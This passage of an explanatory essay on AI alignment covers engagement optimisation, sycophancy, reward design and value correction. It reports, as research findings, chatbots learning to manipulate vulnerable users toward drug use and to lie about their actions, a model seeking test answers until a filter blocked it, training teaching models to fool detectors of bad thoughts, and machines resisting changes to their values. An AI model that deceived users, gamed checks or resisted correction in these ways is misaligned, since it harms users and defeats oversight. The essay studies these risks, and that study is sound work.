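| 0.9 | None, because the user stays away | 0 |

As a platform makes its posts more "moreish", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Visits are longest just when the user gets nothing out of them. The platform could also have reached 15 posts by making them more interesting. If p is 0 and q rises to about 0.933, the user again views 15 posts, but the net benefit is 7.5. Because the two visits are the same length, a platform that relied on visit length could make its users worse off even if it wanted only to make them happy.

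The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is sophisticated, like Beth, and stays away once visits do more harm than good. A naive user might keep coming back when p is 0.9, viewing 19 posts and losing 4 on each visit. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't infer from behaviour.

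Experimental evidence suggests that people use social media more than they want to. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let smartphone users set daily time limits on their own social media apps. People who had this option used the apps about 16 per cent less. The economists estimated that poor self-control accounted for 31 per cent of social media use, although this assumes that the limits show what people want.

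Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked hundreds of Twitter users about tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for them and tweets they would have seen in chronological order. Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets. But the ranking also favoured angry political tweets that were hostile to the other side, and people did not prefer the political tweets it picked. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but also fewer tweets from the other side of politics, so asking people what they want can have drawbacks too. Nobody in the study used the new feed long enough to show whether it made them happier.

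### Training on approval

A chatbot that learns from its users' approval can also influence what they approve of. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, these users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approved when it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them to give in.

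Many real people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist, so Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the users gullible and easily pleased. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their drug use, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored normally on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because the tests didn't include the kind of user it had learned to exploit.

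The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but hardly reduced the harmful advice, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In another, the chatbot stopped falsely telling users that it had booked their tickets, but began talking them out of the trip instead.

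Williams and colleagues studied only simulated users, some of whom behaved oddly, but a milder version of the same thing has happened with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT overly flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

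Flattery is common in less extreme forms too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers also had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more balanced one. Those who got the flattering one came away more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. In the version *Science* published in 2026, the researchers added a third experiment and reported similar effects from a single conversation.

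People in these experiments stated their preference openly, so the problem affects what people say they want as well as what they do. Goodhart's law applies to ratings as much as to clicks. Someone can sincerely rate an answer highly because it hides what they most need to know.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

Ratings can also go out of date. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, by steering the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user.

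On the first day, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones. Yet people with warm chatbots felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, they were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. A month with a warm chatbot had no measurable effect on their emotional health or social lives. Developers usually collect ratings after a single conversation, when a warm chatbot has its biggest advantage.

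Kirk and colleagues see this as wanting without liking, the pattern that Robinson and Berridge find in addiction. They classed 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose while their liking fell. But about a quarter of people would have fit that description if both ratings had moved up or down at random, so the comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 who also talked about their feelings instead of politics. Sadness at saying goodbye is also a rather indirect measure of craving, and much of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot.

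### Addictive design in court

Courts have begun to consider whether companies are responsible for exploiting such weaknesses. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026).

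In August, Meta settled a much larger case, in which American states had accused it of deliberately designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children. A week into the trial, it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction suit with states* (NBC News, 2026) put the sum at up to $16 billion. Meta also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, enforced pauses, no notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts.

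The settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide whether the designs were addictive. The changes still make sense in Kleinberg's model, because a pause gives the reflective self a chance to leave and a cap limits how long the impulsive self can keep going. The company can make both changes without working out what a particular child really wants.

### What should the machine aim for?

The main attraction of having a machine give people what they choose is that it never has to judge them. But choices include compulsions and failures of self-control. Sotala describes a test in which young children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats even though they understand the rule, so a machine that went by their choices would wrongly conclude that they wanted fewer.

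Pleasure seems a better guide in this case, and Sotala defines values partly by what people like. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, also want machines to model feelings and the bodily states behind them. They propose starting with *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that hardly learns to link a cue with a later reward. Its movements should therefore show what attracts it now, without the learned forecasts that complicate human behaviour. But even a perfect measure of human pleasure would leave out things people care about. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want real friends, not just the feeling of having them.

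Harry Frankfurt suggested looking at what people want to want. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he described two addicts with the same craving. One hates it and struggles against it but always fails. The other is glad to be an addict and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Both take the drug, but only the first wants to be free of the craving. That is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about his own desires. A machine that served second-order desires would help the unwilling addict quit and leave the willing one alone.

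This gets the unwilling addict right, but second-order desires can be mistaken too. A woman with anorexia may wish her hunger would go away, though it is a much better guide to her welfare than the wish is. A gay man whose family taught him to be ashamed may want to be rid of desires that do no harm. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, and that Frankfurt had not explained why it should have special authority.

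The machine might instead aim for what someone would want if they knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly. This deals well with false beliefs, such as a gambler's idea that a near miss means they are improving. It could also help when circumstances change. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once gave landowners control of all the air above their land. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine that knew only the old rule would have banned flying. If it had also known why people wanted the rule, it could have seen that planes high overhead did landowners little harm.

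Nobody can observe this better-informed person, so the machine has to guess. When Williams and colleagues let some of their chatbots reason privately before replying, the chatbots nearly always justified encouraging drug use by saying that it was good for the user. Even a sincere guess can be objectionable. A pensioner who has never wanted to stop smoking may reasonably resent a machine that hides his cigarettes on behalf of a wiser version of himself. This problem, paternalism, arises whenever a machine overrules people's choices. It is less serious for the children in the Meta case, since most people accept that adults should sometimes protect children from their own choices.

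In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines should follow norms that the people affected could agree on for the role the machine plays. A good pharmacist, for example, refuses some requests but doesn't monitor what customers eat at home. Such norms would rule out encouraging a relapse, no matter how much the user approved. But people disagree about norms, powerful groups often have the most say in them, and many societies have agreed on cruel ones. Norms also leave many questions open, such as whether to refill the bowl for the man with the crisps.

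Norms seem most useful for setting limits on what a machine may do to anyone. Within those limits, the best single guide to what people want is probably what they ask for in advance, when the temptation is out of reach. The people who set limits on their own apps made this kind of request, and a machine that respects it is much less paternalistic than one that imposes its own limits. If the man asks in the morning for the crisps to stay in the cupboard that night, the machine has good reason to leave them there. It could still be wrong about what he wants, for instance if he asked only because his doctor was in the room.

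## Which designs would keep a learned value sound in unfamiliar conditions?

A machine may correctly learn that the man wants his crisps left in the cupboard and still behave badly in a situation its training never covered. One way to limit the damage is to design its drives to stop once satisfied, as hunger normally does.

### Wanting enough

Late in his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever suggested that a very powerful AI perhaps shouldn't be a reinforcement learner in the usual sense. He called people "semi-RL agents", who pursue one reward until their emotions make them tire of it, then switch to another.

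A designer can get part of this effect by making each extra unit of a good worth less than the one before. Suppose a learner has 10 units of effort to divide between two goods, x and y, with weights of 1.1 and 1. If its reward is 1.1x + y, it puts all 10 units into the first good, since each unit earns 1.1 there and only 1 elsewhere. If its reward is 1.1 ln x + ln y, it does best where a little more effort would earn the same in either good:

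1.1/x = 1/y

This gives about 5.2 units to the first good and 4.8 to the second. A designer's mistakes also do less harm with the logarithmic reward. If the designer swapped the two weights, the linear learner would put all its effort into the wrong good, while the logarithmic learner would misplace about half a unit. But neither would put any effort into a third good that the designer forgot. The logarithmic learner also never has enough, because it always prefers 1,000 units to 999.

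Homeostatic agents have a stopping point because their reward turns negative beyond the set point. They also avoid gambles. At an energy deficit of 4 in Keramati and Gutkin's model, one meal brings a reward of 12 and two bring 16. An even chance of two meals or none is therefore worth 8, less than one certain meal. Yoshida and colleagues review simulations in which such agents learned to move their whole bodies simply because they had to reach food, and report that the method also works on a real robot. They highlight a 2023 experiment by Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own small learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action. This worked better than a single learner in complicated, changing environments. These experiments tested how well agents look after themselves, not how safely they behave around people.

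A learner has to keep track of what it already has in order to know when to stop. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running total to the learner's state and rewards the learner for ending close to the set point. One variant counts only shortfalls, so a machine using it would not be penalised for excess. This would be an extreme version of the human body's weak defence against gaining weight.

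A set point doesn't rule out drastic behaviour, either. A machine that wants exactly 100 units in store can always make slightly more certain that it has them, for instance by posting more guards. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposed dealing with ambition directly, through a utility that levels off:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the amount of whatever the machine wants, and α sets how quickly it has enough. With α at 1, a guaranteed payment of 2 is worth about 0.86. A plan to seize unlimited resources with a 10 per cent chance of success is worth at most 0.1, so the machine takes the payment. With a 99 per cent chance of success, the plan would be worth 0.99 and the machine would prefer it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes similarly warns that a ruthless machine that disliked risk would just wait until it had a really good plan. He also replied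 to the commenter that putting the right motivation into a reward function doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will acquire it.

Hunger also satiates, yet it still misleads people. Participants in Hall's trial stopped eating at each meal, but on the ultra-processed diet they ate about 500 kilocalories a day too many. Satiation limits the harm an off-target reward can do if the stop signal measures the right thing and arrives in time. That limit shifts when the set point does. Yoshida and colleagues cite a model of cocaine addiction with shifting set points, in which drug use escalates even though the agent is still trying to satisfy its needs.

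### Language models with two needs

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, respect satiation when a prompt describes it. In the homeostasis tasks, a model chose how much to consume at each of 100 steps and then read its rewards. Each unit it consumed earned 1 point. If its internal level strayed more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. The level also moved up and down at random.

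Both models mostly kept the level near its target when there was one need, but with two independent needs they often managed well for a while and then pushed one level far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by 5 units at a time and finished 10,978 units above the target. On the second-to-last step it consumed 325 units, which earned 325 points and brought a penalty of about 110,000 points. This behaviour scored disastrously under the reward, so the model was not exploiting a flaw in the reward's design.

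In another task, the models divided up to 10 units per step between two goods. Each good gave a logarithmic reward, and there was a penalty for letting the totals drift apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first good from the eleventh step onwards. Telling the models to balance the goods helped, but some runs still went wrong.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task only ten times per model and described the typical failures without counting them. Today's best models are far more capable and may do better. More importantly, the models read about a satiating reward in their instructions but had not trained on one. The experiment suggests that instructions alone may not make a model stop, but it doesn't show whether training would. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were copying their own recent actions, or that developers' habit of adding different rewards together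 in training encourages all-or-nothing choices. If the second explanation is right, training on logarithmic or homeostatic rewards should help.

### A stated reward as a clue

A forgotten danger calls for a different remedy. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer never thinks of lava, so the reward function says nothing sensible about it. Their solution is for the robot to treat the stated reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, and only in the conditions the engineer had in mind. They assume that

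P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × T)

T is the true reward a robot would earn in the training environment by following the stated reward, and β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Training had no lava, so T is the same whether the engineer hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. The robot therefore learns nothing about the engineer's preferences on lava, though it learns a lot about their preferences on grass.

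Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −20, 0 or 20.

| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
| Around it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

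Uncertainty alone isn't enough to protect the robot, because a robot that maximized average reward would still walk into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the route with the best worst case.

They tested this in simple grid worlds where lava covered about 5 per cent of each test map. Their robot crossed lava much less often than one that maximized its reward exactly as written. They also tested a form of reward hacking in which the robot's two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized. It did less well when the engineer's reward relied on a program that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, since that program could mistake lava for a target.

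The method has a serious drawback, because a robot that avoids everything new will also avoid new things that are valuable. It also assumes that the true reward is among those the robot considers, and that the designer's mistakes are random, but real designers probably tend to forget the same kinds of thing. The experiments covered only small worlds with simple rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extended the method by having the machine ask the designer questions that would reduce its uncertainty.

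Another remedy is to keep the machine's behaviour close to behaviour that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) does this by penalizing a policy for moving away from a base policy under which the proxy and the true aim are correlated. In the earlier example of Goodhart's law, a well-chosen penalty would stop the learner near the point where quality peaked. Someone still has to find the right penalty size, and the base policy has to be reasonably good. The method also restrains useful inventions, as well as harmful ones.

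People can treat their own drives as clues too. A craving for sweet food, for example, is poor evidence about nourishment in a sweet shop. Another commenter on *Reward Function Design* suggested that a machine should treat every reward as a clue, which would give it a reason to avoid actions it can't undo. Byrnes replied that how an agent interprets its reward depends on its algorithm, so a designer can't assume it will do this. Treating rewards as clues also helps only when the rewards are off target. If something corrupts the error signal, the learned value can drift however well the machine interprets its reward.

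### Rewards for thoughts

Byrnes points out that nearly all reward functions in AI depend only on what an agent does or what happens in the world. With such a reward, a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by lying and loses 10 if somebody notices. If people notice 5 per cent of lies, a lie earns 0.5 points on average (1 − 0.05 × 10). An agent with an accurate value function will learn to lie whenever the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent.

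People also get rewards from thoughts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines someone offering to give his spouse a bubble tea if he lets them destroy a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because thinking about the aliens' suffering would hurt. He proposes that designers look for reward functions that similarly respond to what an agent is thinking, so that harm counts even when nobody detects it.

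This relies on the mechanism that keeps a hidden spider frightening, in which a learned predictor generalizes before the brain computes the reward. For compassion, Byrnes thinks the predictor learns about people only when the senses detect a person, and its learning rate is otherwise zero. A friend's absence therefore doesn't teach anyone that the friend's feelings have stopped mattering.

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) reports a similar experiment. Each agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, receiving a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward and a reward of 0.4 from a simulated caregiver for reaching a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver was removed. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the green square, since moving now brought only penalties. Another agent had trained a network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it used those predictions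 as its reward once the caregiver was gone. It kept going to the square as reliably as before. After training on grids with one obstacle, it could also teach itself to handle grids with five, and did about as well as an agent that still had the caregiver.

But when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the network only a twelfth of the training data, the agent learned to drive in loops. Its predicted reward rose while it reached the goal less and less often. An internal reward can extend a value to new conditions, but it can also become another proxy that the agent exploits. The network scored only the agent's position and actions, so the experiment doesn't test the more unusual half of Byrnes's proposal, which is to judge the agent's thoughts.

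Using interpretability tools in training is controversial. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues for doing the research, but describes a further fear that AI companies will adopt such methods to make models more capable and thereby ruin the tools that could reveal scheming.

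A brain may have some protection because, in Byrnes's model, it learns facts from the senses and desires from reward, so reward would have little power to distort its concept of suffering. But people can still choose what to think about. Byrnes observes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that people constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, partly based on which feels better. A machine penalized for thinking about suffering might also learn to avoid thinking about it.

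### Stopping before the fit is too good

A value function that perfectly matches a mistaken reward function will contain the same mistakes. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers pausing some updates to an agent's values while it goes on learning facts. Suppose a machine gets a reward of 1 for honest work, but would get 3 for forcing its operator to give it a top rating. It starts out valuing force at −2. With a learning rate of 0.5, one successful attempt raises that value to 0.5 and a second raises it to 1.75, so the machine now prefers force to honest work. If the designer had frozen the value at −2, the machine would have gone on working honestly, because the design deliberately keeps the value from matching a reward that differs from what the designer wants.

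Byrnes doubts that a designer could just stop all such learning at a certain date. An agent may learn "don't get caught misleading people" before it learns "don't mislead people", since the first is closer to how people visibly react, and stopping early would preserve the wrong lesson. Frozen values can also be mistaken, as when a person with a phobia meets thousands of harmless garden spiders without becoming less afraid. New inventions are a harder problem, because a machine with a fixed desire for "human flourishing" would still have to decide whether some unheard-of technology counted as flourishing. People can think such a case over and see how they feel about it, but Byrnes expects a machine without human-like social instincts to make blatant mistakes, and he offers no solution to the dilemma.

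A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* replied that models such as Claude already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using what they learned from human writing and later training. The commenter also thinks Byrnes gives instinct too much credit and culture too little. For most of history, people lived beside slaves and felt little compassion for them, although their instincts were presumably much like ours. This is a strong objection to copying the instincts alone, but a weaker one to using them as one ingredient, since moral arguments may depend on some existing sympathy.

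In 2026 Byrnes set out his own doubts in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He would give a machine a sympathy reward for other people's pleasure and an approval reward for being well thought of, and leave out spite. But the machine might fail to recognize people as worth caring about, or devote a lot of resources to the welfare of teddy bears. With the sympathy reward alone, it would be rewarded for strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Pride in being honest and respecting people's wishes would have to limit the effect of sympathy, and he doesn't know what balance would achieve this.

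Byrnes also worries that human honesty depends on a slight chance of getting caught, which would vanish for a machine far more powerful than its makers. He thinks a more durable kind of honesty is possible. Someone who hates being confused may come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes hopes to build a machine with that temperament, though he half suspects the plan is too convoluted to survive great changes in power and technology. His programme concerns a future AI that learns much as a brain does, so nobody can yet test it on such an AI.

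### Are simple signals more robust?

An elaborate design goes against Sutskever's instinct. He told Patel that complex things can be very useful, but simple things are useful in a much wider range of situations. He thinks emotions still serve people well in the modern world because they are simple.

He gave hunger as an exception, but it is an awkward one because its simplicity is part of why it misleads people. A circuit that rewards sweetness responds to saccharin as well as to an orange. A prediction error is even simpler, a single number, and a drug that raises dopamine may increase it when nothing good has happened. People who avoid heroin often do so because of something far more complicated, such as remembering what it did to a brother.

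*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines a proxy as hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. If living on cola is sweeter than living on lentils but less nourishing, sweetness is a hackable proxy for nourishment. The paper concludes that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimize. Sweetness was always hackable by this definition, but it worked well enough for ancestors who had no cola.

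Some simple signals have lasted much better. Pain makes people pull away from a hot stove as reliably as it made their ancestors pull away from a fire. The difference may be that food companies test recipe after recipe to find what people can't resist, whereas nobody profits from making burns painless. On this view, a simple signal works well when the world changes by accident but poorly under a determined search for its weak points. That is discouraging for AI, because a capable learner searches for weak points in its own reward function.

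A designer can inspect a short rule more easily than a large network, and Sutskever thinks emotions may be simple enough for people to map. But understanding a mistake in a simple signal doesn't fix it, so someone also has to be able to correct it.

### Correction from outside

People who know that a drive misleads them often find ways to correct for it. A man who has his wife hide the crisps still wants them but can't act on the desire. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted, and this keeps his value for cigarettes from changing. Medicines such as disulfiram, naltrexone and semaglutide work on the reward itself, though people may need to keep taking them for a long time.

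Limiting what a machine can do is the closest equivalent to hiding a bowl of food from a person. Developers can block the machine's access to the code that computes its reward, or require a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. Z.ai's filter, which blocked GLM-5.2 when it looked for test answers, was one such limit. Sutskever would also like to cap the power of the strongest AI systems, though he isn't sure how. Limits help whether the fault is in the reward, the value or the learning signal, but only while the machine can't get around them.

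Changing the machine's reward or its internal activity is the equivalent of medicine. Sofroniew and colleagues did this on a small scale when they added a "calm" vector to Claude's internal activity, which made it cheat less. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, argued in February 2026 that developers should be able to steer training while it is under way. At present they train a model, test it, adjust the method and start again. But steering during training depends on accurate measurements of the model, and Yudkowsky's warning applies here as well, since training may teach a model to fool whatever measures it.

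A machine may not want its values corrected, though a patient usually wants treatment. Someone campaigning for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them perfectly content with the world as it is, because they would stop campaigning. Byrnes expects most capable machines with long-term goals to resist changes to their values for the same reason. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because people often welcome the way their desires change as they get older.

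Reflection could also help a machine detect its own faults, much as a drinker may realize that alcohol isn't worth it and ask for disulfiram. But the machine's judgment may be worse than the reward it would replace, so it would be safer for the machine to report the suspected fault and let people decide whether to change the reward. They would need some way to check the report, because a machine with bad values could also describe a good reward as faulty.
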